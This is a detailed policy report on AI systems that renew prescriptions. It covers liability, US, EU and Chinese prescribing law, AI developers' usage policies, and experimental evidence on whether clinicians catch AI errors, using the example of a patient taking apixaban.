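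Utah's three newer agreements similarly suspend certain state enforcement but give the companies and their clinicians no shield against lawsuits and leave the professional standard of care unchanged, according to Holland & Knight. Prescriptions from the acne service, Nolla Health, carry the identification number of an overseeing prescriber. In HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, confirms that each will have a clinician's name on it even though no person writes it. The number helps a pharmacist find someone to call, but if a patient has a bad reaction, it is unclear what standard of care a court would apply to an overseer who had not read the case.

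### Developers who accept liability

Accountability is clearer when the developer accepts liability for its system, and there is a precedent for this. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and reports a result without a specialist interpreting the image. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for its diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do the same, and the ACP told Utah's licensing board that developers must be accountable for their models' performance.

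Responsibility is easier to assign for an eye examination than for a renewal, however. The company can specify the camera and the image quality, and specialists can establish whether the disease was present. Much as in Matthias's operating manual, the developer is responsible when the system fails within its specification, and the clinic is responsible when its staff misuse it. A renewal system depends on what the patient remembers and which records it can access. The developer has a good defence if the woman hides her bleed, but not if she was never asked about bleeding.

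Making the developer pay for injuries also gives it a financial reason to prevent them. As an invented example, suppose one renewal in 50,000 leads to an injury that costs $300,000 to compensate, for an expected cost of $6 per renewal. Connecting the system to hospital records might add $2 per renewal and halve the number of injuries, saving $3. A developer that pays for the injuries would gain $1 per renewal by making the connection. If doctors' insurers pay instead, the developer would lose $2 per renewal, so it has no financial reason to make the connection unless a customer or regulator insists. The incentive is weaker in practice because many injured patients never claim.

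Liability could also give a developer a reason to refuse too many patients, if the developer has to pay for every bleed after a renewal but for none of the strokes after a refusal. The woman whose system turned her down could have a stroke while looking for another doctor. Liability therefore has to cover wrongful refusals too, but these are harder to prove because the company can say it told her to see a doctor.

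### Approval of each case, or a party who answers

Accountability doesn't require a clinician to approve each case. Medicine already accepts this for vaccines. Under a standing order, a physician approves a protocol, and nurses or pharmacists vaccinate people the physician never meets. The physician is responsible for the protocol, and whoever gives the vaccine is responsible for following it. An AI renewal service could work the same way if a named physician and the company were responsible for the rules, had the power to change or suspend them, and saw enough of the results to know when to do so.

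A nurse who follows a standing order is a licensed professional who can notice that something is wrong with the person in front of her, but a renewal system may miss it. So the company would have to take on more responsibility than the author of a vaccine protocol does. It would need enough insurance to pay for serious injuries, and it could not disclaim liability for decisions it had asked the state to let it make.

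The ACP wants clear lines of responsibility before Utah reduces physician review at all. That is the right order, because a patient should not discover after an injury that the doctor's name was a formality and the company's terms excluded her claim. The responsible party could be a doctor, a company or a hospital. Until one of them has accepted responsibility in a form that a patient can enforce, prior approval has a practical advantage, because the approving doctor normally has a licence to lose and insurance that pays. But that is a poor reason to keep a doctor approving proposals she has no time to read, because her main contribution would be her insurance cover.

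Some decisions call for a clinician who is accountable for the individual case. When the choice depends on how a patient weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, she is entitled to an explanation from someone who knew what she wanted. A company can't provide that by citing its average error rate. For a low-risk renewal of a stable prescription, the patient mostly needs to know whom to call if something goes wrong, and that the person who answers can stop the drug.

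## Where do laws and policies require a human to approve a prescription?

Most prescribing laws require a licensed practitioner to issue a prescription, but they rarely specify how much work the practitioner must do first. Lawmakers wrote the older laws when only people could prescribe, so they had no reason to say that a "practitioner" must be human. Newer rules on AI address human oversight, but they mainly govern how companies build and sell software.

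### The American prescription rule

The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* (2015) sets the federal rule for drugs that are unsafe to use except under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacist may dispense them only on that practitioner's written prescription, on a spoken one that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or as a refill the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing one of these drugs any other way makes it "misbranded", which can bring civil or criminal penalties.

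The rule specifies who must authorise the drug but not how carefully they must do it. The woman's doctor could have included several refills in her first apixaban prescription, and a pharmacist could have supplied each one without any clinician reconsidering her case. The legal difficulty begins when those refills run out and an AI system authorises more.

According to a summary from the University of Illinois College of Law, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen ask in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether prescribing by AI is misbranding, since the statute requires a licensed practitioner. Utah has waived some of its licensing rules for Doctronic, but Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law. The consumer group Public Citizen says it is unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman,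 and that Congress or the courts may have to decide.

According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The federal phrase "licensed by law" gives them some support, because it leaves licensing to the states. But Utah hasn't licensed the system, and promising not to penalize unlicensed prescribing is not the same as granting a licence. Their argument would be stronger if the state legislature had created a licence for AI prescribers.

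The problem is smaller while physicians approve every renewal, because a licensed person authorises each drug. If the system later renews prescriptions on its own under a physician's name, a court may have to decide whether a physician who never saw the case counts as having issued the prescription.

For controlled drugs, such as opioids, the federal regulations in the eCFR require more than a signature. An order issued outside the usual course of professional treatment is not a valid prescription, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills one faces penalties. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, and the pharmacist has a corresponding responsibility. Apixaban is not a controlled drug, so this stricter test would not apply to the woman's renewal.

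The prescription statute also lets the health secretary lift the requirement that a drug be prescribed when that requirement isn't needed to protect public health. For a mild enough acne cream, doing so could be a simpler way to remove the need for a clinician than authorising software to prescribe it.

### Bills that would let AI prescribe

Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in January 2025. According to PolicySoup's summary, also titled *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, the bill would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, approved, cleared or authorised it. Neither condition requires a person to approve individual prescriptions, though a state or the FDA could add that requirement.

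The bill remains in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023) records an earlier attempt to make the same change. The 2025 bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which could imply that current law already allows it. But a court could also conclude that AI doesn't qualify now, because otherwise the bill would be unnecessary.

AP reported in July 2026 that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Oregon, by contrast, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, including that of an advanced practice nurse, since January 2026, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. That restriction doesn't by itself settle whether software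 may renew a prescription without using a nursing title.

Quarles also asks what a pharmacy in another state should do with a renewal that an AI system issued in Utah. If the woman took hers across the state line, the pharmacist would have to decide whether it was valid under laws that assume a human prescriber. The pharmacist might refuse her the tablets because of a legal doubt unrelated to her health.

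### When the FDA exempts decision support

The FDA's rules on software don't require a doctor to approve a prescription, but they give developers a strong reason to involve one. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the agency's reading of the four conditions:

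1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

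The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and how well it performed in testing. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. For the woman on apixaban, it could show the doctor that the system found no recent kidney test.

The guidance discusses automation bias and excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the clinician probably won't have time to review the software's reasoning. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that made urgent uses automatically fail the third condition, but it now considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls the year's changes incremental.

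Routine work can leave a clinician as little time as an emergency. The FDA's examples assume that the clinician has enough time and training to understand the sources, but a doctor with two hours to review 120 renewals doesn't have that time. The condition also depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so the software doesn't lose its exemption just because a doctor accepts every proposal unread. The guidance comes closest to testing the human check when it notes that some developers may need to study whether users can review the recommendations as intended.

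The third condition matters for choices that depend on values. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options, not a single directive. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A system that told the doctor only "continue apixaban" could fit this policy when the facts nearly settle the choice. If stopping would also be reasonable for a patient who fears bleeding more than stroke, the system should present both options.

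The exemption doesn't cover software that makes recommendations to patients, and Doctronic's system deals with patients directly. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of the system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". That sounds much more like a device that makes treatment decisions than a reference tool for doctors. Gerke and her colleagues also ask whether the company should have sought FDA authorisation before the launch.

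The FDA has not taken up that argument. It declined to comment on the Utah programme and said the issue fell outside its purview, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The agency told AP that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care. Comments are due by 19 October. A separate Senate draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The FDA's current guidance is also non-binding, so a developer may argue that its product meets the statute in some other way.

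### Human oversight in the European Union

EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by "a professional person qualified to do so", and member states decide who qualifies. The AI Act adds duties for companies that make or use AI systems. Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it in a particular case, and stop it.

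Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations for people to act on. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital let a doctor reject apixaban proposals but punished her for slowing the queue, she would hardly have the authority the Act requires.

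Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a doctor to approve each prescription. A clinician who supervises a renewal system and can interrupt it might satisfy the article without reading every case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the same article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could therefore have written a similar rule of prior approval for medication, but they did not.

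These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for human oversight, risk management and record-keeping. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

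Most prescribing software would probably fall under the August 2028 date, because software that recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. The digital rights network EDRi feared the amendment would remove such products from the Act's main requirements, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the final text did not fully delete or relocate the list. Until the oversight duty begins, European patients depend on medical device rules and national prescribing laws.

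### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China has the most direct ban on AI prescribing. Its 2022 national rules on online medical care require the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. They also forbid AI software from impersonating the doctor or replacing the doctor in providing care.

China largely limits online treatment to follow-up care for common and chronic illnesses. The ban therefore covers the kind of repeat prescription that Utah chose as a cautious starting point. Both governments consider these patients suitable for remote care, but they disagree about whether software may make the prescribing decision.

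It is less clear how the ban applies to a draft. If an AI system fills in every field and a doctor presses "accept", she has in one sense issued the prescription, but the software generated it. A strict reading of the ban would rule out this form of prior approval, while a looser one would permit it as long as the doctor made the decision herself. The ban could push hospitals towards better review, or it could lead them to describe the same click as the doctor's own prescription.

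### Developers' policies and the doctors' position

A company's contract with the developer of the language model it uses can also require human involvement. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid providing tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance for consumers before it becomes final. Google's policy forbids making automated healthcare decisions without human supervision if they could materially harm someone's rights.

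Anthropic's wording is closest to requiring prior approval. "Appropriate involvement" and "human supervision" might allow a doctor to write the protocol and audit the results instead of approving each prescription. A renewal service could have a state's permission to work without human approval and still break the AI developer's terms. The developer could cut off the service's access, but an injured patient usually couldn't enforce a contract between two companies. A service could also avoid these terms by running a model with a more permissive licence on its own computers.

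The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that AI should support physicians and not replace them, according to Dinsmore, and it has warned that renewals are not "routine checkboxes". In August 2026 the AMA called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk. Cicero's director for health policy attributes the opposition to AI prescribing mainly to health workers' economic fears. Physicians have income at stake and Doctronic has a product to sell, but neither interest is evidence of whether a renewal needs a doctor. The AMA has also called for developers to accept liability for autonomous clinical AI, which would make little sense if it expected a physician to approve every decision such systems make.

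### A required human or a working check?

The rules differ in what they ask of the person and in whether anyone must show that the person's check works.

| Rule | What a person must do | Proof that the check works |
|---|---|---|
| US prescription law | Authorise the drug as a licensed practitioner | None |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Be able to review the basis of a recommendation | User testing in some cases |
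| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, but with no minimum rate of errors caught |
| Chinese rules for online care | Issue the prescription personally as the treating doctor | None in the ban itself |
| Anthropic's policy for consumer products | Review medical guidance before it is final | None |

Article 14 goes furthest towards requiring a check that works, but "effective" could be read in different ways. A regulator might accept a training course and a well-placed override button, or it might ask the hospital to insert known errors and count how many the doctors find. Only inserting errors would measure how likely the woman's doctor is to notice a missing discharge letter.

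In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally poor at the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and the agencies that adopt it shift responsibility to the person supervising it. Green studied government decisions, and a doctor may have more relevant training than an official checking a risk score. But a health regulator could make the same mistake if it treated a doctor's approval as a substitute for testing the software.

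Suppose a regulator would allow a system to renew drugs alone only if it made at most five errors per 1,000 renewals. Because doctors will approve every proposal, the regulator instead accepts a system that makes 20. If the doctors catch a third of the errors, about 13 still reach patients. In general, for a catch rate c, approval leaves patients worse off when

errors accepted with approval × (1 − c) > errors accepted without approval

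With a catch rate of one third, that happens once the regulator tolerates more than one and a half times as many errors.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person is supposed to do. A doctor who is there to catch errors needs the patient's records and enough time. One who is there to explain the decision to the patient needs to know what the patient wants, and one who is there to take the blame needs only a licence and insurance. If a rule doesn't name the purpose, a company can choose the role that costs it least.

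Supporters of required approval reply that even an imperfect reviewer can stop a bad decision. If the regulator had kept its limit of five errors, doctors who caught a third of them would have spared one or two patients per 1,000. Doctors might also notice a fault that nobody had tested for. If an update made the system double apixaban doses, a doctor could reject the first unusual dose before the patient took it, whereas a later review might find the fault only after several patients had taken double doses.

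Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works before they adopt it. He does not propose simply removing the human. A medication regulator could apply this by holding the software to the same error limit whether or not a doctor signs the prescription. A doctor could then still stop a bad renewal, but the company could not use her signature to justify a worse system.

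## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Prior approval makes medication safer only if clinicians stop enough of the AI's wrong proposals. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which researchers give people a machine's advice, make some of it wrong on purpose, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Few of these experiments involve prescribing and even fewer involve language models, so their results apply only loosely to a doctor reviewing the apixaban renewal.

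### How automation bias arises

The doctor can't check everything in a minute or two. She could open the hospital letters, look up the last kidney test, or read the system's summary, which is quickest and seems to cover both. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, found that people become complacent about automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a doctor who fits renewals in between appointments. Both experts and beginners became complacent, and simple practice did not fix the problem.

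A long run of correct advice also gives a clinician a reason to check less. In a study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

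Trust can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. Yet the students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing that it notified them of about 81% of events when it notified them of 94%. They also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted those instructions and the students knew the instruments were always accurate. A doctor who says she doesn't fully trust the renewal system may therefore still rely on it.

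Time pressure makes this worse, according to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), and so does the effort of disagreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool marks it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she risks a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. A doctor can accept the apixaban renewal with one click, but refusing it would mean reading the record, reaching the woman, and making sure she isn't left unprotected against a stroke in the meantime.

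The 2026 article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two faults. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting evidence that is easy to reach. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. A doctor who follows the system without opening the discharge letter shows the weak form. A doctor who reads that the hospital stopped apixaban, but renews it anyway, assuming the system had a reason, shows the strong form. More time might help the first doctor but probably not the second.

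### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

AHRQ warns that if AI models rarely err, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, in which volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

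Checking less can even be a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose something looks odd to the doctor, such as an unusual dose, in 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. If one proposal in ten is wrong, about 64% of the odd-looking proposals really are wrong, and investigating them is clearly worthwhile. If one in 200 is wrong, the share falls to about 7%:

(0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.07

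Thirteen of every 14 investigations would then find nothing. After enough wasted phone calls, a sensible doctor starts to ignore the oddities. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change how often an investigation finds something.

Doctors also get little chance to learn to spot the AI's mistakes. If one renewal in 200 is wrong, a doctor who reviews 50 a month will see an error about once every four months, and if she misses it, she may never find out.

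Patients can still be safer with a better system, even if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 20 errors per 1,000 proposals and doctors catch half of them, while a better system makes five and doctors catch only a fifth. Ten errors reach patients with the first system and four with the second. But the doctors' review prevents ten errors with the first system and only one with the second, for the same amount of reading. As the system improves, the benefit of approving every proposal shrinks faster than the error rate.

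### An experiment with electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case gave a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, exactly one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time.

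In three of the cases, the system checked nothing, and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly warned them about the unsafe drug. In the remaining three, it failed to warn them about the unsafe drug and falsely warned them about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should therefore always check the drug reference.

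| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug (omission error) | 49.1% of cases | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% of cases | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 40.8 percentage points, while incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 28.7 points and commission errors by 56.9 points. Lyell and colleagues also counted all prescribing errors, including copying mistakes, and found 58.8% fewer with correct alerts and 86.6% more with incorrect alerts than with no alerts.

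Students working without alerts spotted the unsafe drug in about 51% of cases, but only in 22% when they had the alert system and it failed to warn them. The faulty system made them miss more than half of the errors they would have caught on their own. Yet even when they knew that nothing else was checking, they missed nearly half of the unsafe drugs. By these figures, the alerts would reduce missed errors overall if the system correctly warned about the unsafe drug in more than about four in ten of these cases.

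Neither longer cases nor interruptions to calculate a dose made the students significantly more prone to automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long and short cases didn't differ enough in difficulty to reveal an effect. But a later analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors had experienced less mental load than those who didn't, which suggests they had left the checking to the system rather than been overwhelmed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) linked the errors to less checking of the alerts. If this carries over to practice, giving a doctor ten minutes per renewal instead of one will help only if she uses the time to look for something the system may have missed.

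Clinicians may miss an AI's mistake even when they open the information that would reveal it. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect called "looking but not seeing". A log showing that the doctor opened the woman's discharge letter would therefore not prove that the doctor took in what it said.

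Students also overrode some correct alerts, often explaining that the drug treated the patient's condition or that the patient already took it regularly. A doctor could easily reason the same way about a woman who has taken apixaban for three years, but would be wrong if she had a serious bleed last month.

In nearly two-thirds of the cases with a false alert, the students left out a medicine that the patient needed. They could have overridden the alert, and the drug reference would have shown them that it was wrong. A false alert is similar to an AI proposal to stop a drug. If an AI system wrongly proposed stopping apixaban, a doctor might accept because stopping looks like the cautious choice, even though it would raise the woman's risk of a stroke.

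These effects may be larger or smaller in practice. The students had little prescribing experience and no real patients. Every case contained a serious error, and the alerts were faulty in half the cases that had them. A renewal system that failed that often would not be used in a clinic. Qualified doctors would probably find more of the unsafe drugs without help, but they would also have had much longer to get used to a system that is nearly always right.

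Experiments with practising doctors have found a smaller effect. In a 2014 study by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 26 British general practitioners chose a prescription for each of 20 invented patients, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their answers. The advice was wrong in six cases. The doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, or about one in six of the cases with wrong advice. But they chose their own answers before seeing the computer's, while a doctor under prior approval usually sees the machine's answer first.

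There is also evidence from real patients. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print an automatic diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, the woman's condition. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians didn't accept the rest, but they could compare each diagnosis with the tracing itself. A doctor reviewing an AI renewal can't make that kind of check if she sees only the data that the system used.

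### Flawed advice from a language model

An alert is a sentence or two about one drug, but a language model can produce a whole argument. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a randomised trial testing whether physicians notice when such an argument is wrong. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, according to the resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

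NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted GPT-4o.

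Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the errors appeared in three of the six cases. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a raw gap of 11.6 points. The reported difference after statistical adjustment is 14 points. They were also 18.3 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the raw gap on those cases would be about 23 points.

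Patel concludes that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology, not education. The trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course, and physicians without any training might have done much worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves to test the physicians. A current model makes fewer mistakes, though the ones that remain may be harder to spot. It matters more that the participants were diagnosing patients rather than checking drugs, and had only six cases, unlike clinicians working through a renewal queue.

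A few cases in one sitting can't show how reliance on AI grows over months. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher describes experiments in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers (as an AI that proposes prescription renewals does) instead of helping them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at catching even obvious errors.

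In a follow-up study with 72 AI-trained physicians, the team behind the Pakistani trial tested a behavioural nudge, a small prompt meant to make people check doubtful advice more carefully (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The physicians again assessed six cases, some with deliberately flawed advice. Testing a nudge suggests that the team doesn't expect training alone to be enough.

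### Do explanations help reviewers?

Developers often respond to automation bias by having the system explain itself, so that a reviewer can see when its reasoning is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of real patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

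Predictions from a sound AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and by 9.1 points with it. That difference could have been due to chance, even though the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the disease.

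Unlike the Pakistani trial, this one compared bad advice with no advice, and the bad advice clearly led to worse results. Other research on medical images has found similar results for explanations. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, but adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

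A language model explains its proposals in sentences rather than highlighted patches, which could help or harm. If a proposal includes "kidney function stable in March", a doctor can compare it with the March result, which is much easier than working out why a patch of X-ray is red. But the sentence also gives her a reason to believe that someone has already checked. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that had tested this directly. An explanation also can't reveal a fact that the system never had, such as a bleed recorded only in the discharge letter.

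### The alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors seem to override too many of the drug alerts they already use. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a large American teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

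If we apply both figures to 100 alerts, doctors would override about 73, rightly in 44 cases and wrongly in 29. Most of these overrides are sensible, because a rule that flags every possible interaction will mostly flag harmless ones. But the habit of overriding alerts also makes doctors dismiss warnings they should heed. Only 2.2% of overrides of kidney function alerts were appropriate, and this kind of alert might stop a wrong dose of apixaban.

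How often doctors override alerts varies widely between hospitals and kinds of alert. The studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46% to 96%, with 29% to 100% of overrides judged appropriate.

Doctors can both trust machines too much and ignore them, because both habits come from learning what usually works and no longer examining individual cases. Most alerts are irrelevant, so doctors learn to dismiss them. If most AI proposals are correct, doctors will probably learn to accept them. Convenience reinforces both habits, since dismissing an alert or accepting a proposal is the easiest way for a doctor to carry on with her work.

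A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are reviewing carefully. Doctors who refuse 20% of an AI's proposals might be alert, or they might be refusing good proposals out of irritation or habit. To tell the difference, someone has to check whether the refusals were right, as Nanji and colleagues did for overrides.

A cautious developer might add warnings such as "check kidney function" and "ask about bleeding" to every proposal. These would address the omissions that reviewers find hardest to notice, but doctors will soon stop reading them if the same two warnings appear on every renewal.

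### Will reviewers lose the skill to review?

Prior approval assumes the clinician could have made the decision herself. If she stops making such decisions, she may lose the ability to tell when the AI gets one wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the decline.

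The AI may not have caused the decline. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. Even if the AI did cause it, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out, not because they had lost a skill. A few weeks without the AI might then restore the old habit.

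The finding only partly applies to prescribing. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to spot a growth before the camera passes it, while a doctor reviewing a renewal can stop to look up the drug and return to the record. She is less likely to forget that apixaban can cause bleeding than to lose the habit of asking whether the patient has fallen, started taking ibuprofen or missed a blood test. If the system routinely asks these questions, she gets little practice asking them and may not notice when it leaves one out.

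How much practice a clinician loses depends on the rest of her job. A family doctor who approves AI renewals for an hour a day and prescribes unaided the rest of the time will probably keep the skill. A doctor employed only to approve AI proposals might lose it, and a newly qualified doctor in that job might never acquire it. The Polish study is a reason to watch for this problem, but it can't be used to estimate how fast or how much prescribing skill would decline.

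### Does accountability sharpen attention?

Supporters of prior approval can reply that a doctor whose licence is at stake will check more carefully than Lyell's participants, who were students given two cinema vouchers for taking part. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested a version of this idea in *Accountability and automation bias*. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid, and some knew they would have to justify their performance afterwards.

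Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who had to answer for their response times or how well they kept the aircraft on target did not. The researchers attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better than the students' own.

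A doctor with 120 renewals to review in two hours is mainly held accountable for speed, whatever her contract says about care. Her manager sees how long the queue is every day but may never learn which renewals she wrongly approved. The experiment suggests that her employer would have to judge her on whether her decisions were right, so someone would have to check a sample of them. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute, because most missed errors never lead to one.

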